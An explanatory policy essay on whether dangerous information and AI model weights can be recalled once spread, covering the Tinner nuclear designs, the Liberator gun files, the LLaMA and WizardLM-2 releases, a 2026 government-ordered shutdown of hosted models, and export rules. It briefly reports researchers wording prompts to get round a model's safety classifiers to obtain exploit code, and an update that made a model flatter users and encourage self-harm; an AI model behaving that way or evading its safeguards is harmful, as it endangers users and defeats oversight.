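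President Pascal Couchepin announced the destruction on 23 May 2008 and said it would keep the designs away from terrorists. Crail, in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, quotes a diplomat who thought a country with so many secret bank accounts could "guard a few CDs". The diplomat suspected that the government wanted to hide the family's work for Western intelligence agencies. The parliamentary committee also found the security argument unconvincing. The cabinet had taken sixteen months to examine the risk and could not point to a specific threat, and the committee judged the destruction disproportionate.

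IAEA inspectors helped to identify the sensitive documents and oversaw the destruction at the Swiss government's request. They could confirm what happened to the material they were shown, but they depended on Swiss officials to collect all the sensitive material, and the officials had missed some.

On 16 December 2008 a prosecutor found copies of some of the documents in the federal prosecutors' own archive. The Swiss Parliament's annual oversight report, *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), traces how they got there. In 2006 the federal police had copied their final report on the case, with its 39 folders of attachments, for their own use. They offered the prosecutors' office a set too, and it accepted to save some photocopying. Staff put the set in a locked archive for lack of space and forgot about it. Other copies had reached two federal courts with the family's appeals. The oversight committee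 blamed the officials in charge of the destruction for not checking systematically where people had made, sent and stored copies.

An IAEA expert sorted the rediscovered papers in March 2009. The weapon designs came to 103 pages, or 58 once officials had removed the duplicates.

The Swiss government hoped that the IAEA would take the designs, but the agency declined. It advised that a state without nuclear weapons should not, in principle, possess such documents. It said that using them in a prosecution could be acceptable if very few people had access, and that destroying them afterwards would be the safest course. In June 2009 the cabinet decided to destroy the weapon designs at once and put placeholder sheets describing them in the court file. The courts objected that this might prevent a fair trial. In July an investigating judge had the federal police's offices searched for the papers,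 but obtained only a safe that might have contained the keys.

The cabinet eventually agreed to wait. A federal court accepted a plea bargain from the Tinners in September 2012, according to Swissinfo, and the justice ministry destroyed the 58 pages early the next year with IAEA representatives present. The ministry gave the IAEA a few uranium enrichment documents that the agency had requested. The Swiss Federal Council announced in *Après l'entrée en force des jugements Tinner* (2013) that none of the documents it had ordered destroyed remained in Switzerland, but it made no claim about other countries.

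Considerable evidence indicates that copies existed elsewhere. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the digital designs, and asked how the authorities could recover them without knowing who those people were. Crail cites a report that investigators also found one of the designs on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. The IAEA's September 2008 report on Libya, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, confirmed that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, including some on weapon design. A diplomat told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Arab News, that the IAEA had known since 2005 of an advanced design the network was offering electronically.

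None of this establishes who received a complete set. Iran and North Korea had both been customers of the network, but Crail considered it uncertain whether either had the advanced design. Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its designs.

The destruction prevented a leak from the Swiss archives and let the government show that it was not keeping weapon designs for itself. But the destruction did not remove the designs from anyone who already had them, and it deprived investigators of evidence, some of which might have helped them find out who else had copies.

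### A printable pistol and 100,000 downloads

On 5 May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas organisation run by Cody Wilson, published files for 3D-printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Three days later, the US State Department told Wilson to take them down, along with files for nine other gun components. According to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal, the department relied on arms-export law, which restricts "technical data" about certain weapons. Because foreigners could download the files, publishing them online could count as exporting them.

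Wilson removed the files from the organisation's own site but doubted that anyone could remove them from public access, saying that was perhaps "an impossible standard", Smithsonian Magazine reported. He told Popular Science (2013) that people had already downloaded the design more than 100,000 times, "so it's like, I mean, we win." That figure came from Wilson himself and may include repeat downloads by the same people. It also excludes any copies that downloaders passed on to others.

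Many of the downloads had come through Mega, a file-hosting service based in New Zealand. By 10 May, the day after Wilson took the files down, they were also available through The Pirate Bay, according to *Blueprints for 3D handgun take refuge in Pirate Bay* (Macpherson, 2013). The Pirate Bay is an index of files that users send directly from their own computers to one another, so there is no central store that a government could order someone to empty. The site told reporters that it had never removed anything under outside pressure and never would. Gizmodo Australia suggested that the order had increased demand for the files.

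Defense Distributed sued the government in 2015, arguing that the order violated its right to free speech. The courts refused to suspend the order while the case continued, but in June 2018 the government settled. It agreed to let the organisation publish the files, to remove such designs from the export rules, and to pay nearly $40,000 towards the organisation's legal costs. The files went back on the organisation's site for a few days in July. Several states then sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the government's change of policy.

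In 2020 the federal government moved most of these files from the State Department's export rules to the Commerce Department's. The new rules still required a licence to post ready-to-print gun files on the open internet. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed the move to go ahead.

In response to the settlement, New Jersey's attorney general threatened in July 2018 to sue Defense Distributed if it kept publishing gun files for use by the state's residents, according to Courthouse News Service's *Third Circuit backs New Jersey’s crackdown on 3D-printed gun code* (2026). Later that year, the state also made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone there who was not a licensed gun manufacturer, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains.

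Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the New Jersey law. On 12 February 2026, the federal appeals court for New Jersey ruled against them. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, writes for the court that the case "treads fresh ground" on the constitutional protection of computer code. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the judges accepted that the First Amendment can protect code as speech, but Defense Distributed had not supplied enough facts to show that its files were expressive.

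New Jersey has won for now, but the two sides describe the decision differently. Everytown Law (2026), which litigates for gun control, presents it as confirmation that the Constitution allows states to regulate these files. Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to legal technicalities and supposed gaps in the evidence. The foundation has a point about the reasoning, since a publisher with a fuller account of what its code expresses might do better.

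The court refused to rehear the case in April, which left the restrictions in place (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something "without more", or only code with further signs of expression. The justices did not have to take the case (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*).

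Laws like New Jersey's can deter an organisation with a known address and give prosecutors an offence to charge. They may also make the files harder for casual searchers to find. But the 2018 law applies to distribution, so it doesn't require anyone who downloaded the Liberator in 2013 to delete it. The original takedown probably didn't delay anyone willing to search a file-sharing site.

### Secret files in few hands and published files in many

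The chance of withdrawing every copy falls quickly as the number of holders rises. If the authorities can identify every holder, and each one has a 99 per cent chance of giving up all their copies, whatever the others do, the chance of withdrawing every copy is about 90 per cent with 10 holders and 37 per cent with 100.

| Holders | Chance that no copy survives | Average number of holders who still have one |
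|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 per cent | 0.02 |
| 10 | 90 per cent | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37 per cent | 1 |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 1,000 |

If 99.99 per cent of the 100,000 complied, about ten would still have the file, and any one of them could publish it again. Very high compliance is therefore close to useless when a large group has the file, though it is enough when the group is small.

By this arithmetic, the Tinner designs should have been manageable, since the network may have had only a few dozen members and customers, but the authorities had no list of them. The Tinners would not reveal where they had stored the designs, and Pakistan did not let the IAEA question Khan. With so few holders, finding one more could have made a real difference, but nobody could tell whether they had found them all.

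Secrecy at least slowed the spread of the nuclear designs. A smuggler has a reason not to give away a design he hopes to sell, and a government that buys one has a reason to guard it. Swiss authorities ordered the files destroyed more than three years after seizing them, and the designs may still have been in few hands by then. The State Department acted within three days of the Liberator's publication but was already too late. A developer would also be too late if it took down an AI model that many people had downloaded.

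Even when there are only a few holders, they may refuse to give anything up. The two laboratories that officially hold the smallpox virus are known, and WHO inspects both, but the United States and Russia have wanted to keep their samples. The World Health Assembly can postpone the decision with little harm because the stock is small, guarded and not spreading. A government could not have postponed a decision about the gun files in the same way, because people were already copying them.

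Where people need more than information to cause harm, a government can control the other things they need. An IAEA expert told the chairman of the Swiss parliamentary committee that the Tinner pages did not contain all the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon. A builder would also need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, scarce materials that governments can guard no matter who has the designs. Making the Liberator required only a 3D printer, plastic and a few ordinary parts, so the authorities had much less to control once the files had been released.

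## AI models: published weights compared with a hosted model that was switched off

People downloaded the files for a printable pistol about 100,000 times before its publisher took them down, and a popular AI model can pass that number in a day. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was getting more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. Those may include many repeat downloads by the same company's servers. But if only one download in a thousand produced a lasting copy, there would still be more than 3,000 new copies every month.

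OpenAI could not have reversed that release, but a few months earlier it had easily withdrawn an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, and users did not have to do anything. Hosted models can also be shut off completely, as in June 2026, when a US government order led one company to cut off every user of two leading models on the same day.

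### How copies spread after publication

A developer usually publishes a model by uploading its weights, split into several large files, to a site such as Hugging Face. The site can count downloads but cannot track what people do with the files afterwards.

Some people upload a model's published weights to other sites. These copies, called mirrors, keep working if the original page disappears. Others share the files through BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer system that splits a file into small pieces. People who have some of the pieces send them to others while downloading the rest. A short code calculated from each piece lets the recipient check that it matches the original, so people can safely accept pieces from strangers. The file stays available as long as the people online have all the pieces between them.

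Users also compress models, usually by quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight instead of two, a model with a trillion weights shrinks from two terabytes to 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, gives the example of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 18 direct derivatives on the site, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized. A quantized file doesn't match the original byte for byte, so a site that searched only for exact copies would miss it.

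Derivative models make the stock even harder to define. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) does not count a model as derived if it only shares another model's design or code. But people make derivatives of derivatives, and they merge two or more models into one. An order to delete a model would have to specify how many generations of derivatives it covered, and whether it covered a merged model if only a tenth of that model came from the banned one.

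Often nobody has recorded which existing model, or parent, a published model was built from. According to *modelDNA* (2026), Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Uploaders may leave the field for a model's parent blank, and nobody verifies what they enter. Earlier researchers found no documented parent for more than 60 per cent of the site's models.

Researchers can partly fill this gap by comparing the weights themselves. *modelDNA* counts at least ten papers since 2024 on signs of ancestry that survive fine-tuning, merging or compression. Its own method compares small samples of weights and can estimate what proportion of a merged model came from each parent. Its designers considered a false accusation worse than a missed derivative, which makes sense for settling disputes over credit. A government trying to remove every copy would have the opposite priority.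 It would also need access to a suspect model's weights, so the method can't find a copy on a disconnected drive.

Many copies of published weights end up in private storage, often for good reasons. In July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to investigate a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says one benefit was that none of the attacker's data, or the credentials it mentioned, left the company's systems. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that the US government can run OpenAI's open-weight models on classified networks with no outside connection and no relationship with OpenAI.

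### What a developer or hosting site can still do

The simplest response is to delete the page hosting the weights. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, who may not know where else to look. It does much less to stop a motivated person, who can look for a copy hosted elsewhere or kept by someone. Hosting sites can also ban derivatives modified for harmful purposes, but Tse and colleagues warn that a model's use restrictions often get lost when somebody uploads a derivative.

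A developer can change the licence, but normally only for people who obtain the model afterwards. OpenAI published its 2025 models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence with an "irrevocable" grant of copyright permission. Even if a developer can end the licence, the files keep working, so the developer would have to identify the holders and take them to court, probably in several countries.

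Legal notices work mainly against hosting sites. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a site that promptly removes material after a valid copyright complaint is protected from liability for what its users uploaded. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains that without this protection a single claim can carry damages of up to $150,000, so sites have a strong reason to comply. But a notice to GitHub doesn't delete a copy on a user's laptop. A developer that lets anyone redistribute its model also has no obvious infringement to complain about, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects model weights at all.

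### LLaMA: a controlled release that lasted a week

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered a set of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the whole set on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The four models together had 118 billion parameters, or about 236 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Someone with a home connection of 100 megabits a second could download them all in just over five hours.

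CyberScoop reported that the link to Meta's leaked model spread quickly and that several torrents were soon available. Someone asked Meta to add a torrent link to its own GitHub page. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the leak as the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak and said it still believed in sharing its models with researchers.

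Users uploaded copies to GitHub and Hugging Face, "promptly" according to *Runaway LLaMA*, and Meta asked both sites to remove them. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records that someone answered the complaint on one page by calling the repository "merely a dataset dump" and suggesting two other repositories on the same site for more copies.

On 20 March 2023, Meta sent GitHub a takedown notice for a repository called llama-dl, alleging that most or all of the copies made by other users also infringed its rights (Meta, 2023). GitHub removed the entire network of 403 repositories. These contained a tool for downloading the weights from elsewhere, but not the weights themselves. The removal came more than two weeks after the leak, and GitHub had no control over the torrents that distributed the weights.

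That July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for public download, so most people no longer had much reason to look for the leaked version.

The LLaMA leak shows the risk of giving copies of a model to approved users. Tse and colleagues list controlled downloads among the ways to keep many of the benefits of openness without the full risk of publication. Controlled downloads may achieve this while every recipient keeps the files private, but Meta's restriction held for only about a week. If the same researchers had been able to use LLaMA only on Meta's computers, they could not have studied it as thoroughly, but they would have had no weights to leak.

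### WizardLM-2: deleted within hours

Microsoft researchers announced WizardLM-2, a fine-tuned version of Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral 8x22B, on 15 April 2024. Microsoft deleted the published model from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. According to Android Authority, the team apologised the next day for having "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test, which checks how readily a model produces abusive or hateful text.

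Several people had already downloaded the model and put it back on both sites, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Windows Report's *Microsoft's efforts to take down the unrefined WizardLM 2 go in vain* also reports that users copied it to various distribution channels within those few hours.

At least one company was also offering the model to customers, who could keep using it without downloading anything. OctoAI, which ran open-weight models as a service, had put WizardLM-2 online almost as soon as it appeared. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, a post from the same week, still invited readers to try the model. The company listed it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so anyone searching its list for "WizardLM" would have missed it.

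These two cases are weak evidence of how people would respond to a serious danger. Microsoft had missed a test and had not announced any harmful finding, and Meta was defending a research licence, so most holders had no strong reason to delete their copies. Criminal penalties or clear evidence of danger would probably persuade more people to delete them. But both companies had lost control of the weights before any government could realistically have responded, and a law passed later would still have to be enforced against people whom nobody had identified.

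### Why one surviving copy is enough

Suppose there are 1,000 independent copies of a model, and the authorities have a 99 per cent chance of finding and deleting each one. The chance that they delete every copy is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.004 per cent, and on average ten copies would remain.

| Chance of finding and deleting each copy | Average number left out of 1,000 | Chance that none survives |
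|---|---|---|
| 99 per cent | 10 | 0.004 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 1 | 37 per cent |
| 99.99 per cent | 0.1 | 90 per cent |

A single surviving copy of a model's weights can be used to replace all the copies that were destroyed. If everyone who has the model passes it to one new person each day, one copy becomes more than 1,000 in ten days. An enforcement campaign might take years and make the model scarce for only two weeks.

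Real copies are not fully independent, because one order to Hugging Face could remove hundreds of them together. This makes the calculation look too pessimistic, but the copies on public sites are also the easiest to remove. Suppose the authorities are certain to delete 990 public copies, and the other ten are on private drives, each with a 50 per cent chance of being found. The chance of eliminating the model is then about 0.1 per cent, the same as if the public copies had never existed.

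Destroying 99 per cent of a mine stockpile removes most of its defensive value. Finland once had more than a million antipersonnel mines, enough to lay about 750 for every kilometre of its border with Russia. If it had destroyed 99 per cent of them, it would have had seven or eight per kilometre, which is hardly an obstacle. Getting back to a million would cost about €99 million at the price Finland now expects to pay, and it would have to wait for factories to make them. By contrast, someone who keeps one of the last ten copies of a model can still do everything with it that they could before, and can supply everybody else at almost no cost.

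*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares published weights to encryption software rather than to uranium centrifuges. It argues that restricting access to open-weight models, on its own, moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern, and it recommends controls on computer hardware instead. The argument seems right about people who already have a copy, since a takedown gives them a reason to stop sharing openly, but less convincing about casual users, many of whom would give up.

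### Agreement on irreversibility

Bengio and colleagues agree with Tse and colleagues that nobody can reverse an open-weight release. The Bengio report had advisers nominated by more than 30 countries, and the Tse framework comes partly from Z.AI, a company that publishes powerful models. Z.AI's agreement is especially persuasive because its commercial interest in releasing weights gives it a reason to play down the problem. One passage in the framework calls release "difficult or impossible to reverse", while others rule out reversal altogether. The stronger wording is correct if reversal means recall, though a developer can still slow down further distribution.

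Bengio and colleagues conclude that developers should evaluate a model's risks before release, including what someone could do after modifying it, though they do not recommend particular policies. They also note that a developer cannot make downstream users install a corrected version. People can also remove the safeguards built into a published model.

Tse and colleagues account for irreversibility in a decision procedure with three zones. Developers may publish a green-zone model in full, should restrict or phase the release of a yellow-zone model, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model. If new evidence moves a published model into the red zone, the developer can no longer undo the release, so under the framework the response must shift to the wider "ecosystem". Measures for that stage include tracing derivatives and having hosting sites check who their users are. These could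 make a dangerous model harder to obtain, but they would not remove it from anyone who already had it.

### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

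The US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They worded their prompts so that Fable would identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes it as an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. According to the Miami Herald, the department threatened "prompt criminal and civil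 penalties" if Anthropic did not comply.

The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown at 12:25 the next morning, about seven hours after the order arrived. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

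Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company said it had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the exploit. One of them, Kimi K2.7, came from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if its findings are right, the shutdown did little to keep the reported capability from attackers.

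Access came back in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. According to Mayer Brown, the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic.

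Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked a larger number of harmless requests. It had also promised to report security risks and to work with the government on future releases. Cybersecurity News reported that the Commerce Department kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

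The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote access to software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that such letters are fairly common in the chip trade but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

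### What made the shutdown possible

Anthropic had never published the weights of either model, and both ran only on computers that it or its cloud providers controlled. The government could therefore stop hundreds of millions of people from using Fable by ordering one American company to act. It did not have to search anyone's computer or ask another country for help.

Anthropic also had to cooperate. Bove cites a report in Politico that the company had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. A hosted model can therefore be switched off only if its developer is willing to do it or a government can compel it. An American order would have had much less force against a developer based in China.

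The shutdown was quick, but an order about foreigners also cut off American companies that were using Mythos to protect their systems, because Anthropic could disable an account far more easily than it could establish the holder's nationality. Axios reported that losing access to Mythos had also weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

There were no distributed copies to recall, although Anthropic called the government's action "recalling a commercial model". The company suspended a service and kept the weights, so it could restore Fable within a day of the controls ending. A state that locked its mines in a depot for 18 days and then reopened it would not have disarmed. The suspension was less strict than even that example, since a treaty would normally require seals and inspectors at the depot. The order did not require Anthropic to seal or delete anything, and it did not stop the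 company's American employees from using the models internally.

The shutdown also could not take back any text or code that Fable had written for customers during the three days it was available.

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same order would have come three days too late. Anthropic could have deleted its download page on the evening of the order, but everyone who already had the weights could have kept using them. The State Department's order to remove the gun files also came three days after they were published.

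### Unpublished weights can still be counted and destroyed

Before publication, model weights are more like a declared chemical stockpile than a file on the internet. Only the developer and its contractors hold copies, and they can say where those copies are. A government could require them to declare each copy and send inspectors to check how they store it. Inspectors could identify and count exact copies of the weights using the same kind of short codes that BitTorrent uses to check pieces of a file.

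An accurate declaration would still take work, because developers save intermediate versions during training, make backups, compress models to run them more cheaply and place copies in several data centres. Swiss officials overlooked a set of nuclear documents in their prosecutors' archive, and an engineer could just as easily forget an old backup. But the number of copies is manageable. If there are 20 copies and each has a 99 per cent chance of being deleted, there is an 82 per cent chance that none survives, and good access records could raise that further.

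Inspectors could watch a company erase its storage, but this would not prove that the company had declared every copy of the model. Inspectors in Syria had the same difficulty with chemical weapons. The company could also train a similar model if it kept the data and software, so a lasting agreement would need to cover those too or monitor new training.

A developer can let other people test a model and still be able to delete it. When Z.AI prepared to release GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it first let selected security partners evaluate the model under controlled conditions, then opened access more widely through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until it published the weights, it could have cancelled the release and deleted every copy. Tse and colleagues present this as an example of choosing the right form of release, but the order of the steps matters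 just as much, because publication was the only step that could not be undone.

A developer could no longer eliminate a model once someone had stolen its weights. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but an owner may not notice a theft because copying a file leaves the original in place. They report that security varies widely between developers, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Developers could make some improvements fairly quickly, but securing buildings and hardware supply chains would probably take years.

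A thief, such as an intelligence agency, might guard the weights as carefully as the developer did. The model would then have two holders, instead of the thousands it could have if the weights were published. But even if the developer deleted every copy it had declared, in front of inspectors, the thief could go on using the model.

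## How laws and draft treaties treat weights already published

China, the United States and the European Union have begun to regulate model weights, but all three have let people keep the copies they had already downloaded. Their rules differ in what they require of developers and in how they treat the next release, so they also differ in whether a developer gains by publishing early.

### China's draft export catalogue

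On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and science ministry published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The AI entries cover large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. The controls do not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes.

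Fourteen of the 40 technologies would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reports in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the prohibited group includes models trained on key sensitive national data and agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Caixin, a Chinese business news site, reports in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) that the restricted list would cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

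Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, mentions two other numerical tests in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* ("What the 'Chinese AI ban' is about"). One is whether training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the other is whether the model's performance ranks among the world's ten best. The top-ten test is unusual because a model can drop out of the top ten without changing, as competitors improve. In published answers to journalists, the ministry also promised to take outdated technology off the list. The controls would therefore shift to newer models and gradually stop applying to older ones, including unpublished ones.

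Those answers, which Xinhua also reported, set out how the ministry would treat different ways of taking a restricted model abroad:

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Published the weights before the controls | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new weights | Simplified licence, such as an automatic one |
| Installs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Simplified licence possible |
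| Installs the model at a foreign customer's site | Ordinary licence |
| Offers access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Outside the controls |

Under these terms, a developer that wants to install a restricted model in one foreign bank's data centre must apply for a licence, which officials could refuse. Oddly, if it publishes the same weights for everyone, including the bank, it gets a licence more or less on request. The draft also takes the opposite approach to the American order of June 2026, which treated remote access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export.

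Beijing's support for open weights makes more sense as industrial policy than as a way of keeping capabilities inside China. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing supports open weights because Chinese companies are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5 per cent of America's computing power. Publishing a model lets developers elsewhere improve it, gives Chinese chipmakers something to design for, and puts Chinese technology into use abroad. It also wins customers who distrust a Chinese service. A director at Z.AI said that in the American market "people just don't accept your API".

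With an automatic licence, the ministry would still learn of each release at the time and have a record of who made it, and it could add conditions later without a new law. A Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), suggests that the draft could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight.

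The duties fall only on the exporter in China, so nobody abroad who has downloaded a Chinese model would have to register, delete or report anything. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or sell control of it to a foreign owner. This interim rule also covers exports that were under way but unfinished. Exporters must give the recipient, the destination and the expected price on the form, which is awkward for a developer giving its weights to the whole world. Yuyuan Tantian, an account that was defending the policy, nevertheless reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. If the report is right, registration delayed those releases by less than a week.

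The comment period ended on 15 November, and registration continues until the final catalogue takes effect. The announcement does not specify whether leaked weights have entered the public domain. Meta's first LLaMA models became public through a leak. If the same happened to a Chinese company's restricted model, it would be unclear whether the company still needed a licence to send the same files to a customer.

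### Stricter Chinese proposals, and why Beijing has waited

Some Chinese scholars want tighter limits on new releases. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control at a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, according to Cheung and Wang. Developers would file ordinary open-source technology with a regulator, submit frontier technology to a security assessment and export controls, and in principle keep core national-security technology closed. Huang Li would ban publication of any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems.

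Both proposals concern what developers may publish in future. If officials added a model to Huang's list after its release, they would mainly help people who want such a model to find it.

In July, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The October draft is milder than the restrictions they discussed, at least for open releases.

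Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, offers several reasons why Beijing has not stopped open-weight releases. The most relevant here is that the best open Chinese models are, in the usual Silicon Valley view, about six months behind the best American ones. Chinese officials may therefore expect a new danger to appear in an American model first, which would give them time to block the matching Chinese release or require changes to it.

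This strategy is reasonable for dangers that show up quickly, but it would not help if somebody found a harmful use for a model two years after its release. By then the Chinese equivalent would probably also be public, and the draft's legacy clause would protect it. Webster expects Beijing to step in only when the security risks that nobody can mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He thinks officials might change their minds if someone demonstrated that AI could help develop a new pathogen, but that would also come too late for any published models already capable of giving that help.

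### The American rule that ended before it applied

The Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, the same figure that Yuyuan Tantian gives for the Chinese draft. The licence requirement did not apply to published weights.

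That exclusion followed an older principle of US export law, which lets people send information abroad once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it. The Commerce Department also judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks for the time being.

The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best published one. A hostile government would have no reason to steal the weaker model when it could download the stronger one. But this meant that any developer in the world could widen the exemption by publishing a more powerful model, without any decision by American officials. Suppose an American company's closed model rated 80 on the measure officials used, and the best open model rated 70. The company would need a licence to export its model's weights. If a Chinese developer then published a model that rated 85, the company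 would no longer need the licence.

This was at least realistic about what the control could achieve, since guarding a capability everyone already has wastes effort. It also made the policy depend on decisions by foreign companies that the United States could not regulate.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with it. Cheung and Wang (August 2026) found that nothing had replaced it and that the US government had no legal tool for controlling model weights. They cite Chinese legal scholars who had noticed the gap and expected Chinese models to spread as a result. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) is more hopeful about export controls, provided they apply at the right chokepoints.

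### Banning models by country of origin

By July 2026 the debate in Washington had moved from American exports to Chinese models held by Americans. Cheung and Wang note that people were discussing a ban on open-weight models from particular countries and a requirement to label models by origin.

A practical problem with such a ban was that American users already had the files. That same month, Hugging Face had used its own copy of Z.AI's GLM 5.2 to investigate a break-in. A law could order the company to stop using the model, and a company with lawyers and auditors would probably obey. But neither the US government nor Z.AI could disable the copy. If people instead used a Chinese model through an API, network operators could cut off most of them by blocking the service.

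Officials would also have to decide which models were Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen family has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. A strict rule would treat Singapore's model as Chinese, while a loose one would let an American company relabel Qwen as American after brief fine-tuning. Under either rule, the label would often depend on what the uploader chose to disclose.

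Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would have prohibited imports of Chinese AI technology starting 180 days after it became law. The import ban would not have covered copies of DeepSeek's weights downloaded before it took effect, so the delay would also have encouraged people who might want a Chinese model later to download one immediately.

### The EU's two extra years

The European Union's AI Act gives developers of older models more time to comply. Its duties for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2025. They fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the act's rules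 for high-risk AI systems, but not the 2027 deadline.

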